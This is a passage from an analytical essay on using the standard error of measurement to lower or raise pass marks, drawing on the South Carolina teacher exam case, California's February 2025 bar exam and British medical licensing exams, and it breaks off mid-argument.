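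The state relied on the ETS study to meet its burden. The plaintiffs questioned 81 of the participants under oath and argued that many had not prepared or had misunderstood their instructions. The court accepted that there was some confusion but considered the results trustworthy enough. It added that the adopted cuts were well below the study's and so provided "a substantial margin of error". The court was treating the reduction as an allowance for possible mistakes by the panels. That is reasonable, but the SEM is the wrong measure for it, since it describes chance variation in candidates' scores and not error in panelists' judgments.

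The court considered candidates' luck in discussing the old score of 975. It recognised that a lower cut fails fewer qualified candidates but passes more unqualified ones, and left the state to decide how to balance the two errors. It suggested that a state with a teacher shortage might do better to provide "a less than fully competent teacher than no teacher at all", and that accepting some unqualified teachers for the public good would not violate Title VII. The court was more permissive about teacher supply than the current *Standards* are.

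The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *National Education Ass'n v. South Carolina* (1978) without hearing argument or giving reasons, so it endorsed the outcome but not necessarily the lower court's reasoning. Justice White, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented. He pointed out that the 1976 cut scores, even after the reductions, would disqualify 83% of black applicants and 17.5% of white applicants. His main objection was that ETS had compared the exams with the content of training courses but not with the job of teaching. Lowering the pass mark cannot answer that objection, because it concerns what the exam measures rather than how precisely it does so.

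The new cuts also had opponents within the state. *Hon. Cyril B. Busbee* (1978), a letter from the South Carolina Attorney General, records that by December 1978 legislators had arranged for a single score of 975 to return automatically if they took no other action in their 1979 session.

### What the ruling does and does not support

Testing manuals have since cited the case as authority for lowering a panel's cut by one, two or three SEMs. The court did uphold cuts that a board had lowered by those amounts, but it set no general rule. It judged the board's adjustments, including those for supply and demand, reasonable as a whole, and never explained why the maths cut was lowered by three SEMs and the English cut by one. It also did not say whether the panels' original cuts would have been unlawful, so the case allows a state to lower a cut but does not require it to.

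*Teacher Licensure Assessments* (Wright, 2024), a memo recommending the special education cut of 145 to Maryland's state board, says that ETS aims for states to stay within two SEMs of the recommended score in either direction, and that this process "ensures legal defensibility". The court in the South Carolina case upheld reductions of three SEMs, so the case does not establish a limit of two. It offers even less support for raising a cut by two, because the court was reassured by the adopted scores being below the panels' figures. A state that raised its cut would probably exclude still more candidates from groups with lower average scores. If Title VII applied, the state would have to justify demanding more than its own panel had expected of a minimally competent teacher.

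## The California bar exam of February 2025: two reductions in a row

American states that lowered the pass mark on a teacher exam usually did so once. For California's bar exam of February 2025, a psychometrician recommended a pass mark well below the panels' figure, and the examiners then lowered that by two standard errors of measurement (SEMs) to compensate candidates for an exam that had gone badly wrong. The State Bar of California runs the exam twice a year, and anyone who wants to practise law in the state has to pass it. The Supreme Court of California sets the pass mark, and the State Bar's Committee of Bar Examiners advises it.

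### What went wrong

Half of the exam result comes from a written part, with five essays and a longer task called the performance test, and half comes from 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar used to buy its multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the Multistate Bar Examination but does not allow remote exams. To save money, the State Bar commissioned new questions and hired Meazure Learning to run the exam online and at test centres, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

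About 4,200 people sat the exam. The platform froze and crashed, and some candidates never saw the documents they needed for the performance test. Two-thirds of candidates answered a survey afterwards. Among respondents, 79% reported a delay between typing and seeing the text, and 75% said copy and paste did not work, according to the State Bar of California's April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

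The State Bar had corrected scores individually after a software failure in July 2021. Its staff confirmed that the failure had affected 2,429 candidates. For each disrupted answer, they estimated a score from the candidate's other answers and the difficulty of the question, and used the estimate if it was higher than the actual score. This method requires knowing whose answers were affected and having enough unaffected candidates to measure how hard each question was.

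The State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*, filed with the petition, describes how staff tried to sort the February 2025 candidates by how much disruption they had suffered. Candidates' own reports often did not match the other records, and the company's logs of technical problems were incomplete. Among 4,107 candidates who used laptops, staff found only 319, or 8%, with no sign of disruption on any measure. When they ignored reports of problems and looked only at the length, number and timing of answers, the figure was 1,523, or 37%.

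Chad Buckendahl, the State Bar's psychometrician, concluded that the data were too unreliable to support different adjustments for different candidates. The committee decided to lower the cut for everyone instead. It also asked the court to let it fill in missing answers with statistical estimates based on the candidate's other answers and the question's difficulty. The estimates applied to 382 candidates on the multiple-choice part and 45 on the written part.

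### From 647 points to 534

Because the new questions had no link to earlier exams, the State Bar needed a new cut in raw points. It convened two panels with largely the same members, a mix of new lawyers, their supervisors and law teachers. It also dropped 29 of the 200 multiple-choice questions, most of them because weaker candidates had done better on them than stronger ones. The petition contains four possible cuts:

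| Cut | Multiple choice (out of 171) | Written (out of 700) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels' recommendation | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| Psychometrician's recommendation | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| One SEM below the psychometrician's | 117 | 430 | 547 |
| Two SEMs below the psychometrician's (adopted) | 114 | 420 | 534 |

In the petition, the State Bar of California describes 120 as two "standard errors of the mean" below the panel's 129. That phrase normally refers to the error in the panel's judgment, in which case one standard error would be 4.5 questions.

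Buckendahl also chose 120 because a cut of about that number would produce the same pass rates as in the two previous Februaries, roughly 45% for first-time takers and 29% for repeat takers, if the February 2025 candidates were equally able. Buckendahl had told the panel that successful candidates in those years would typically have answered between 110 and 124 of the new questions correctly, and its members still chose a higher number.

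The professional *Standards* rule out moving a cut to control how many people pass. Buckendahl instead used pass rates as a rough substitute for equating, the statistical adjustment that keeps a pass mark equally demanding when the questions change. This works only if the groups are equally able, and the evidence on that is mixed. *February Bar Exam MBE Score Sinks to All Time Record Low Again* (Zaretsky, 2025) reported that candidates elsewhere in the country did unusually badly on the Multistate exam that month. If California's candidates were weaker too, a cut of 120 was too generous. But their average written score was at least ten points higher than in the two previous years.

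The written part was a bigger problem. The panel's cut of 518 was equivalent to 74 points out of 100 on each essay, while the average candidate scored about 60. If the written part alone had decided the result, only 1.8% of candidates would have passed. The panelists were probably reading the marking scale differently from the graders. Buckendahl set aside the panel's figure and recommended 440, which would give the written part about the same pass rate as the multiple-choice part at 120. Britain's Academy of Medical Royal Colleges advises boards to keep the result of a sound process even if nobody passes, but few licensing bodies would be willing to do that for an exam with thousands of candidates.

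The committee then lowered the cut by another two SEMs, or 6 questions and 20 written points, because of the disruption. Buckendahl explained that candidates score within two SEMs of their observed score about 95% of the time. As shown earlier, that supports raising a cut as much as lowering one.

The committee recommended a total cut score 113 points lower than the panels did. The psychometrician's changes, which relied mainly on past pass rates, accounted for 87 of those points, and the allowance for disruption accounted for the other 26. The adopted cut therefore reflects past pass rates much more than the panels' judgment of what a competent lawyer should be able to do.

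### The order and the results

The committee approved the total of 534 by ten votes to one on April 18, 2025. The Supreme Court adopted that total and the estimates for missing answers on May 2, and ordered a return to the Multistate exam in July. The State Bar of California told candidates about the court's decisions the same day.

Three days later the State Bar of California announced that 55.9% had passed, the highest rate for a spring exam since 1965. Fewer than 34% had passed in February 2024, according to TaxProf Blog's *Pass Rate on California's February 2025 Bar Exam Hits Historically High 56%*. The rate was 62.1% for first-time candidates and 53.2% for repeat candidates, nearly double their usual 29%.

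About one percentage point of the increase in the pass rate came from a separate reward. In November 2024 the State Bar tried out 49 of the new questions on volunteers, and it gave those who answered at least 28 correctly an extra 20 points on the final scale, where 1390 is a pass.

The committee made two more changes after the results came out. Graders normally read some candidates' written answers a second time and average the two marks, but for this exam the committee told them to use the higher mark. The change applied to candidates with scaled scores from 1350 to just under 1390, according to the Daily Journal's *More than 200 added to February Bar Exam pass list*, and another 227 people passed. The committee also replaced low marks on the performance test with estimates based on the candidate's essays, and 80 more people passed.

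Averaging two marks cancels out some of the graders' error, whereas taking the higher one favors errors that help the candidate. If graders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the higher of two marks is too high, on average, by a little more than half the typical error in a single mark. Candidates who had already benefited from a lower pass mark therefore got a second allowance for error in the marks.

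The California State Auditor estimates that the adjustments together raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65.3%. Those figures are not comparable with the 55.9% because they include lawyers from other states, who take only the written part and pass more often. The lower pass mark and the estimates for missing answers account for 22 percentage points of the increase, and the two later changes account for about seven.

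### How large the two SEMs were

The committee described its total of 534 as two SEMs below 560. The checks that follow are original calculations from the State Bar's figures.

If two SEMs are 6 questions and 20 written points, one SEM is 3 questions on the multiple-choice part and 10 points on the written part. The committee's total assumes that the SEM of the whole exam is 3 + 10 = 13 points. That would be right only if everyone who was unlucky on one part was equally unlucky on the other. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the SEM of the total is smaller:

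SEM of the total = √(3² + 10²) = √109 = 10.4 points

The 26-point shift is then about 2.5 SEMs. That figure assumes raw points are added together, but the State Bar converts both parts to a common scale and weights them equally. If the errors in the two parts are independent and about the same size on that scale, lowering both cuts by two SEMs lowers the overall cut by 2 × √2, or about 2.8 SEMs. A bad day that affected both parts would correlate the errors and bring both figures closer to two.

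These results depend on the SEMs of 3 and 10 being right, and both look too small. A formula by the psychometrician Frederic Lord gives the conditional SEM for a candidate with x right answers out of n:

conditional SEM = √(x × (n − x) ÷ (n − 1)) = √(120 × 51 ÷ 170) = 6 questions

This is twice the figure the committee used. Lord's formula assumes that each candidate gets a separate random sample of questions from a large pool, so it overstates the error when everyone answers the same questions, though rarely by as much as half.

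The exhibits filed with the petition do not explain the difference. In them, the State Bar of California reports a reliability of 0.89 for the multiple-choice part but gives no standard deviation and no calculation of the SEM. It also reports that about 34% of examinees would pass that part with a cut of 120, and 43% with a cut of 117. If scores follow a bell curve, those rates imply a standard deviation of about 13 questions, and the usual formula then gives an SEM of 13 × √(1 − 0.89), or about 4 questions.

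The SEM of 10 points for the written part is even harder to accept. Pass rates of about 34% at 440 points and 44% at 430 imply a standard deviation of about 38 points, so an SEM of 10 would require a reliability of 0.93. Six answers marked by hand are unlikely to give more reliable scores than 171 multiple-choice questions. With a reliability of 0.80, the SEM would be 17 points.

Two other figures in the exhibits suggest that people used the term loosely. In the slides for the November trial, lowering the cut by one SEM moves it from 29 to 28 questions out of 49, but Lord's formula gives an SEM of 3.5 questions. The committee's resolution calls the drop from 129 to 120 "two standard errors of measurement", which would make one SEM 4.5 questions, although the committee used 3 for its own reduction. The petition's wording, "standard errors of the mean", avoids this contradiction, but the exhibits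 do not show how anyone calculated the panel's error either.

If the SEMs were 4 questions and 17 written points, the committee's reduction would be about 1.8 SEMs of the equally weighted total instead of 2.8, so the errors in its calculation may have largely cancelled out. On the multiple-choice part, two correctly calculated SEMs would probably have been at least 8 questions, which would have put the cut at 112 or lower. The committee lowered this cut by less than its description implies, but neither the court nor the candidates could have known this from the published figures.

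### Disruption is not random error

A more basic problem is that the SEM does not measure the harm the committee wanted to repair. It estimates random error, which can raise or lower a score, whereas frozen screens and lost typing time lower scores and rarely raise them.

Suppose a fault lowers every candidate's score on the invented exam by 6 points. The spread of scores, the reliability and the SEM of 3 points all stay the same, so a board could not detect the loss from any of them. Lowering the cut from 70 to 64 would restore exactly the original results. That this reduction equals two SEMs is a coincidence. If the fault had lowered scores by 1 point, the right correction would have been 1 point.

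When some candidates lose more points than others, no single cut is right for everyone. Suppose half the candidates lose 12 points and the other half lose nothing, so that the average loss is still 6. With a cut of 64, a candidate who just meets the standard and lost nothing has a 98% chance of passing, because the lower cut makes up for a loss they did not have. A candidate of the same ability who lost 12 points has a 2% chance, as if the cut had gone up to 76.

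The committee may also have compensated for the average loss twice. Buckendahl chose 120 by finding the cut that would pass the usual share of candidates on their actual February 2025 scores, which already included the effects of the disruption. If the disruption had lowered every score by five questions, the cut that passed 34% of candidates would also have been five questions lower. So if the group was as able as earlier ones, the total of 560 already made up for the average harm. The committee then took off another 26 points for the same reason.

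The 560 cut could not correct for the unevenness of the harm. Some competent candidates had lost far more than the average, and nobody could identify them, but a lower cut for everyone rescued some of them. The case for giving candidates the benefit of the doubt was stronger than after an ordinary exam, because the uneven disruption added to the usual uncertainty about each score and the State Bar was responsible for that disruption. However, the lower cut also let candidates who had lost little or nothing pass with lower scores, and many of them were below the standard.

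The alternative was to test people again. The State Bar did this for 78 candidates who had been unable to submit much of the exam, and it waived the fee for a later exam for nearly 3,000 others. A new exam gives better evidence of competence than a lower pass mark, but candidates would have had to study for months more and delay starting work because of the State Bar's mistakes. The committee could reasonably have thought this unfair, but the SEM is irrelevant to who should bear the consequences of those mistakes.

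### The State Bar's defence and its critics

In its petition, the State Bar of California called the lower pass mark "psychometrically sound for measuring minimum competence". It cited the reliability of 0.89, stronger candidates' better performance on the typical question, and the higher written scores.

None of this supports a pass mark of 534 over 560 or any other number. The reliability would be the same at any pass mark. The written scores may have been higher because the essay questions were easier or the graders more lenient. If candidates really did perform better than in earlier years, that weakens the case for compensating them. The State Bar was arguing both that the disruption had seriously harmed candidates' performance and that candidates had done as well as usual or better.

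Tom Umberg, a California state senator, called the pass rate a "huge deviation", according to Bloomberg Law's *Over 200 More California Bar Takers to Pass After New Adjustment*. A high pass rate could result from a pass mark that is too low or from an unusually strong group. The State Bar assumed that this group was no stronger than earlier ones when it worked out the 560. On that assumption, most of the extra passes went to people who would have failed in another year.

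Other critics were more concerned with the questions than with the cut. Buckendahl's company, ACS Ventures, had written 29 of them with ChatGPT, and the court learned of this only after the exam. The California State Auditor criticised the State Bar for letting one company write questions, check how well they had worked and advise on scoring, but did not object to the use of AI itself. Another 54 questions came from an exam for first-year law students. A commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, objected that some of the questions had been written for a purpose other than testing whether a new lawyer is minimally competent.

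The court shared some of these doubts. In its order, it accepted that the exam had enough reliable questions but said it "remains concerned over the process used to draft those questions", the Daily Journal reported. Katie Moran, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, hoped the justices would scrutinise any later request to use another supplier's questions without adequate validation.

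### The cut for July

The State Bar had planned to keep the pass mark from February 2025 and equate later exams to it, which would have made any allowance for that exam's problems part of the permanent standard. The committee avoided this by recommending 534 for February only, and Buckendahl advised convening new panels after the July exam.

When the court ordered a return to the Multistate exam, the State Bar no longer needed new panels because it could again link scores to those of earlier years. The court's standing pass mark of 1390 on the final scale still applied. In July 2025, 54.8% of candidates passed, compared with 53.8% a year earlier, according to the State Bar of California.

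The pass rate among repeaters, however, fell from 23.6% to 12.4%. One likely reason is that many people who would normally have failed narrowly in February and passed in July had already passed in February. Some of them would have been competent by July anyway, so the lower pass mark gave them their licence sooner. But about three-quarters of repeaters fail even in a normal July, so others who passed in February under the lower mark would probably have failed in July.

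## Raising the cut to protect the public: medical exams in Britain

California's examiners lowered the cut to compensate candidates, but several bodies that examine doctors in Britain raise it. They add one standard error of measurement (SEM) to the standard that their examiners' judgments produce, so a candidate who only just meets that standard will usually fail. They accept these wrong failures to keep out weaker candidates who would otherwise pass by luck.

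### The argument for the public

Patients are poorly placed to judge a doctor's competence, so they depend on the licence. Someone whose diagnosis is missed may never find out that another doctor would have spotted it, and a person who arrives at hospital by ambulance does not choose who treats them. Passing a candidate wrongly can affect thousands of patients over a career, none of whom had any say in the decision, whereas a wrong failure directly harms one candidate.

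A candidate who fails can usually sit the exam again, whereas licensing bodies rarely retest someone who has passed. A higher cut can also offset the extra chances that resits give to weak candidates. On the invented exam, these are the chances of passing within three attempts, if errors are independent and nobody improves in between:

| True score | Cut of 70 | Cut of 73 (one SEM higher) |
|---|---|---|
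| 67 (below standard) | 40% | 7% |
| 70 (just meets it) | 88% | 40% |
| 73 (above it) | 99.6% | 88% |

Raising the cut by one SEM leaves the candidate below the standard almost no chance of passing, while most candidates at 73 still pass eventually. It does the most harm to the candidate at exactly 70. In practice, many candidates who fail then study and improve before trying again, which reduces the harm to them and means that some weak candidates deserve their later pass.

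The strength of this argument depends on how closely newly qualified people are supervised. *Determining whether Community Health Workers are 'Deployment Ready' Using Standard Setting* describes a test that was also meant to keep clients safe, but whose panel lowered the cut by one SEM, partly because someone who narrowly missed it might be safe to work with extra supervision. A newly qualified consultant or family doctor has much less supervision, so it is harder to catch someone who passed by luck.

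### The study that examiners cite

*The practical value of the standard error of measurement* (Hays, Sen Gupta and Veitch, 2008) is often cited for adding one SEM to the pass mark. Of the 1,571 candidates studied on a new undergraduate medical course, 132 had borderline or lower scores. Hays and colleagues sorted these students into four bands: within one SEM of the pass mark on either side, one to two SEMs below it, two to three below, and more than three below. About 45% of the 132 were more than one SEM below the pass mark.

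By the third year group, a student's band predicted very well whether they would get extra teaching and an immediate resit, repeat the year or leave the course. This would be less impressive if staff were already using the bands to make those decisions.

Hays and colleagues concluded that the SEM helps a school make confident and defensible decisions about students at or below the borderline, and that it could support a decision tree focused on patient safety. Bands let a school treat a near miss differently from a bad failure, whereas a higher cut only fails more people. Their abstract does not recommend adding one SEM to every cut, so the study is weak support for a fixed upward shift.

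### How the exam for doctors trained abroad sets its cut

Many doctors who qualified outside the UK take the PLAB test before they can practise there. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, sets the test at the level of a doctor in the second year after graduation. The clinical part is an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates deal with a different clinical problem in each of a series of rooms or booths, called stations, usually with an actor as the patient.

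Matt Homer, a University of Leeds researcher who has worked as a paid consultant to the exam's panel, describes the scoring in *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (2023). One examiner in each station gives the candidate up to four marks in each of three areas, or domains: gathering information and technical skill, managing the patient's care, and interpersonal skills. The examiner also gives an overall grade of 0 for a fail, 1 for borderline, 2 for satisfactory or 3 for good.

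The exam's statisticians use the grades to set each station's cut by a method called borderline regression. They plot every candidate's marks out of 12 against the overall grade and fit a straight line through the points. The cut is the mark on the line at the borderline grade. Examiners grade real people rather than imagining a minimally competent candidate, as an Angoff panel must, and the cut adjusts to the station's difficulty.

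Suppose the line for one station is:

station marks = 3 + 2.5 × grade

At the borderline grade of 1, the line gives 5.5 marks. If all 16 stations had the same line, their cuts would add up to 88 out of 192. Suppose also that total scores have a standard deviation of 16 and a reliability of 0.75. The SEM is then 16 × √0.25, or 8 marks, and adding it raises the cut to 96.

One SEM is a bigger step on a clinical exam than on most long written ones, because a dozen or so stations give a less reliable score than a couple of hundred questions. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* puts the SEM at roughly half the standard deviation of total scores. The SEM is also half the standard deviation in this example, but less than a third of it in the invented written exam. *Examination Assessment Metrics*, from Britain's Faculty of Sport and Exercise Medicine, gives 2024 SEMs of 4.5%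 of the marks for a 12-station clinical exam and about 3% for several written exams.

### Three more margins

PLAB also raises its pass mark before adding the SEM. *A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) reports that the exam sets each station's cut where the line reaches a grade of 1.2, just above borderline, instead of 1. In the example, this raises the station cut from 5.5 to 6 marks and the sum from 88 to 96. Adding the SEM, also 8 marks, brings the final cut to 104. On a real exam, the increase from using 1.2 depends on how steeply marks rise with grades.

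Candidates must also pass a minimum number of stations, so that high scores in a few cannot make up for poor ones in most of the others. Until 2024 the minimum was normally 10 out of 16. Now it is the number of stations that a candidate at the overall cut would typically pass, which is found by fitting another line between candidates' total scores and the number of stations they passed.

The exam always rounds the required number of stations up. Across 466 exams with 16 stations, the average requirement was 9.0 stations before rounding and 9.5 after. Nearly all of these exams required 9 or 10 stations, and a few required 11.

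Adding the SEM may therefore raise both the overall cut and the number of stations a candidate must pass, because the number of stations is calculated from a cut that, as Homer's description implies, already includes the SEM. On average, each extra percentage point on the cut adds about 1.85 percentage points to the share of stations required, so an SEM of 4% of the marks would add a little over one station out of 16.

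### How many doctors fail because of the SEM

Homer's report covers 549 exams between January 2024 and November 2025, with 32,234 candidates. About 7,400 of them appear more than once because they resat.

| Result | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both requirements | 20,535 | 63.7% |
| Failed only on total score | 1,793 | 5.6% |
| Failed only on number of stations | 1,916 | 5.9% |
| Failed both | 7,990 | 24.8% |

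Neither this report nor Homer's earlier paper separates out the candidates who failed because of the added SEM, but the table gives an upper limit. If the GMC stopped adding the SEM to the total score but kept the station requirement, only candidates who failed on total score alone could benefit, so at most 5.6% of candidates would change from fail to pass.

If the station requirement also came down, the number could be larger. Total scores on an earlier version of the exam had a reliability of 0.76, which makes one SEM about half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, roughly 15% of candidates, or nearly 5,000 people, scored within one SEM below the cut. Some of them would still have failed on stations, so the true effect of the SEM is probably below 15%. The GMC could calculate it exactly by rerunning the same data without the SEM.

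Homer did make this comparison for the station rule. Under the old fixed minimum, 59.0% would have passed instead of 63.7%. The new rule turned 1,522 failures into passes and only 7 passes into failures. Homer concludes that the new rule is working well, mainly because the requirement now adjusts to the difficulty of the stations, as the modelling had predicted. The data don't cover how the 1,522 performed as doctors, so they cannot show whether the old rule was protecting patients or just failing competent people.

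The same gap affects the other margins. Each has a reason, but someone has to decide how much protection they should provide together. A panel that wanted a margin of one SEM, and also reads its cuts at 1.2 and rounds up, has a larger margin than it may realise.

### Emergency medicine and Aberdeen

The psychometrician at the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) explains in *Setting the Pass Mark* (February 2026) that an Angoff panel sets the standard for all the college's written exams. The college uses the panel's figure as the cut for the Primary exam and adds one SEM to it for the Intermediate and Final exams.

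In the college's worked example, the panel's total for a 180-question paper is 107.12. Adding the SEM of 5.72 gives 112.84, which rounds to 113. This raises the cut from just under 60% of the questions to almost 63%, and 24% of candidates pass. If the paper had a reliability of 0.9 and scores followed a bell curve, about 35% would have passed at the panel's total, so roughly one candidate in ten would have failed because of the added SEM.

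The example also shows how much a single mark can matter. After the college removes three unfair questions, the sum is 111.065 and the cut is 111, which 27% of candidates reach. The stated policy is to round to one decimal place, which would make the cut 111.1 and fail everyone with exactly 111.

RCEM does not explain why it adds no SEM to the Primary exam. One good reason would be that a candidate who passes the Primary by luck must still pass the later exams, while one who passes the Final by luck is close to working as a consultant. On this view, a college should add the SEM where the fewest checks remain. But RCEM also adds one SEM to both of its 16-station clinical exams, according to its *Standard setting in an OSCE*, and one of these sets the standard for a doctor's first day as a registrar, with years of training still ahead. Both exams set the cut for each station midway between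 a borderline fail and a borderline pass, unlike PLAB.

Some medical schools raise the cut in exams that students take before they qualify. The University of Aberdeen's *MBChB OSCE passmark* (2021) requires medical students to score at least the sum of the station cuts plus one "root mean square error" for the whole exam. They must also pass at least two-thirds of the stations. In some stations, such as resuscitation, a student who misses one critical step can fail whatever their marks.

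The rule gives no formula for the root mean square error, which need not equal the SEM because it normally measures how far points scatter around a fitted line. Aberdeen requires this margin from everyone but also uses it in the student's favour. If a student with extenuating circumstances missed the cut in one station by less than this amount, and passing that station would mean passing the exam, the board may discuss letting them through. In such a case, the school has a particular reason to think the low score is misleading.

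### From 1.64 SEMs to the new general practice exam

The argument for raising the pass mark to protect the public is strongest in general practice. Doctors training to be general practitioners (GPs), the British term for family doctors, must pass the exams of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) before they can work unsupervised.

The college's old clinical exam had 13 stations and a larger shift than PLAB's. Its cut was the examiners' standard plus 1.64 SEMs, which leaves a candidate exactly at the standard with a 5% chance of passing. External reviewers estimated the SEM at around 4.7% of the marks, so the shift was about 9 marks out of 117 (RCGP, 2018). They thought the shift was appropriate because the exam protects the public, and they wanted the college to keep it.

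The reviewers did not trust the SEM itself. The college calculated it from Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that the reviewers thought made the scores look more precise than they were. Candidates took the same stations in three parallel groups, each with its own examiners, and alpha counted differences in how harshly the examiners in each group marked as differences in candidates' ability. The reviewers wanted the college to use generalizability theory, which separates the sources of error, and expected it to give a larger SEM. The college replied that a generalizability analysis in 2009 had agreed with its usual figures, and it planned another.

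The present exam, the Simulated Consultation Assessment, began in November 2023. Candidates carry out 12 consultations online with actors, and a different examiner marks each one in three domains. Examiners also grade each performance on a scale from fail to pass, and the college uses borderline regression to set the cut. Candidates do not have to pass a minimum number of consultations. The college does not state in its public explanation of its pass marks how many SEMs it now adds.

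### The complaint about 36 scores

In November 2025 a group of assessment specialists complained to the GMC that the new exam's cut was too low. They included Richard Wakeford, who had helped develop the two previous exams. The GP magazine Pulse reported their case in *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC*. They argued that the college had calculated reliability as if each candidate had 36 independent scores, three from each consultation, when there were only 12, and that this made the reliability too high and the SEM too small. They estimated that the cut was 2 to 3 marks too low as a result, and that more than 150 candidates a year passed who should have failed.

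The argument turns on how Cronbach's alpha works. For an exam made up of k scores:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k scores ÷ variance of the total)

When candidates who get one high score tend to get others, the total varies more and alpha rises. The formula treats all such agreement as a sign of real ability. This is reasonable for scores from separate consultations with separate examiners, because a candidate who does well in most of them is probably good.

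Three scores from the same consultation can agree because of luck, which is then counted as ability in alpha. A harsh examiner may mark a candidate down in all three domains, and a candidate who happened to see a similar patient last week may do well in all three.

As an extreme case, suppose an exam has 12 station scores, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two. Alpha is then 0.75. Recording every score three times adds no information about the candidates, but alpha calculated from the 36 scores is 0.92, and the SEM falls from 0.50 to 0.28 standard deviations.

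Real domain scores are not copies of one another, so the effect is smaller. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between two domain scores from the same consultation and 0.15 between scores from different ones. If the total has a standard deviation of 12 marks, which would fit the averages and top marks that the college publishes, the results are:

| | From 12 station scores | From 36 domain scores |
|---|---|---|
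| Cronbach's alpha | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| SEM | 5.9 marks | 4.1 marks |

The cut would then be about 2 marks too low if the college adds one SEM, and 3 marks too low if it still adds 1.64 SEMs. The correlations are invented, but they show that an error as large as the critics allege is plausible.

PLAB provides good evidence that the same chance factors strongly affect all of a candidate's scores within a station. Homer's 2023 paper found that differences between examiners explained 16% of the variation in station scores and differences between candidates only 11.6%, with about two-thirds unexplained. A candidate's marks in one station therefore mostly reflect that station and that examiner, and splitting them into three does not change this. Even the critics' preferred calculation may overstate reliability, since the reviewers of the old exam thought alpha did so for other reasons as well.

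### What 150 extra passes would mean

The estimate of 150 candidates does not look exaggerated. Withnall's *MRCGP Annual Report covering 2024/25* records 5,998 attempts at the exam that year, about 69% of them successful. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 marks, raising the cut by 2 marks would have turned about 370 of those passes into failures. Many of these candidates would have passed at a later attempt, so the number kept out permanently would be much smaller.

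However, most of them would not be unsafe doctors. Even if the SEM is too small, candidates have to score above the examiners' standard to pass. Suppose the college adds one SEM of 4.1 marks when the correct figure is 5.9, and the average score is 84. Nearly nine in ten of the candidates who pass because of the mistake would have true scores that meet the examiners' standard, so fewer than 20 of 150 extra passes would be wrong.

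Raising a cut usually has this drawback, and the college may well think it worth accepting. If so, it should get the full margin it chose, rather than a smaller one caused by a mistake in the formula.

Correcting the mistake would affect candidates who qualified abroad more than UK graduates. Withnall reports that 93.7% of first-time candidates from UK medical schools passed, compared with 53.6% of those who had qualified abroad. Far more of the candidates who qualified abroad score close to the cut. On the same rough assumptions, raising the cut by 2 marks would lower their pass rate by nearly 7 percentage points and the UK graduates' by a little over 2. This difference gives the college another reason to show that its margin is the right size, though it does not make a correctly calculated cut unfair.

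### The college's defence and the regulator's response

The RCGP says in *Marking and results for the SCA* (amended June 2025) that it designed the exam around the three domains and therefore calculates reliability "at the domain level", to reflect how consistently candidates perform across consultations within each domain.

This could describe a different calculation from the one the critics attack. If the college calculates a separate alpha for each domain, each alpha uses 12 scores from 12 consultations, each marked by a different examiner. The problem would return when the college combined the domains into an SEM for the total, because a harsh examiner lowers all three marks from a consultation together, and these errors do not cancel out as independent errors would. Designing an exam around domains is a good reason to report on each of them, but it does not remove this dependence between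 marks.

Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, told Pulse that the college's method differed from that of some other clinical exams but was "robust and evidence-based", and that the exam had been approved against the GMC's standards. She declined to say more while the complaint was under consideration, but denied that the college had failed to engage with Wakeford. The college could settle most of the argument by publishing alpha and the SEM calculated both ways, along with the number of SEMs it adds.

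When Wakeford first raised the matter, the GMC replied that its standards did not require a detailed explanation of how a college calculates reliability. It described the calculation as part of the college's local processes, "which we don't approve, or quality assure". The approval that Hawthorne cited is therefore little evidence of whether the disputed calculation is sound.

After the formal complaint, the GMC told Pulse that the letter raised "some very serious concerns" and that it was looking into the matter. It does not appear to have published a decision since. In March 2026 the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges issued guidance, *Quality assurance processes for exams* (2026), after the GMC raised concerns about errors in postgraduate exams. These included marking errors that had harmed candidates, according to Clinical Services Journal's *GMC welcomes new guidance to strengthen quality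 assurance in postgraduate medical exams*. The guidance does not rule on the GP exam. A marking error that fails a doctor is more likely to prompt a complaint than a cut set 2 marks too low, which patients are unlikely ever to learn about.

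## What psychometricians object to, and the replies

The critics of Britain's general practice exam wanted the college to calculate its standard error of measurement (SEM) correctly, but they did not object to raising the pass mark. Other objections are to using the SEM to move a pass mark at all, whether up or down.

### Whether a shift changes the standard

Random error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and the panel has already decided what a minimally competent candidate should score. If the panel says 70 and the board adopts 73, the board appears to demand a more capable candidate than the one the panel described.

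Michael Kane's account of what makes a pass mark valid supports this objection. As Margolis and colleagues explain it, a pass/fail decision depends on two assumptions. The descriptive assumption is that the pass mark corresponds to the performance standard, and the policy assumption is that this standard suits the exam's purpose. A board that wants safer doctors could change the policy by asking its panel to describe a more capable candidate. If it keeps the same description and adds 3 points to the pass mark, the two no longer match.

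The reply is that the panel's 70 is a true score, while the cut applies to observed scores. The board can keep 70 as the standard and still decide what observed score to require for a license. Measurement error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but passing someone wrongly and failing someone wrongly may not be equally harmful. Leaving the cut at 70 is also a choice about those harms, since it gives a candidate whose true score is 70 an even chance of failing.

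Cizek offers a way to reconcile the two positions. Borrowing from the legal idea of due process, he defines standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules". On this view, a shift that the board wrote into its rules beforehand is part of setting the standard.

The reply works only if the board publicly reports the standard and the shift separately. A board that announces 73 as the level of minimum competence misreports what its panel said. The Buros Center for Testing, whose rules Foley and Owens quote, requires clear reporting of both the recommended cut and the final adopted cut.

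### What one or two SEMs imply about harm

Few boards explain why they move a pass mark by one SEM instead of half an SEM or two. Kane argued that the tolerance for each kind of error should depend on the risk it carries, and a round number of SEMs doesn't obviously reflect anyone's view of that risk. But one can infer from the size of the shift what view of the risk would justify it.

Consider a candidate who scores exactly at the proposed cut. Passing this candidate risks a wrong pass, and failing them risks a wrong failure. The cut is in the right place when the two risks balance:

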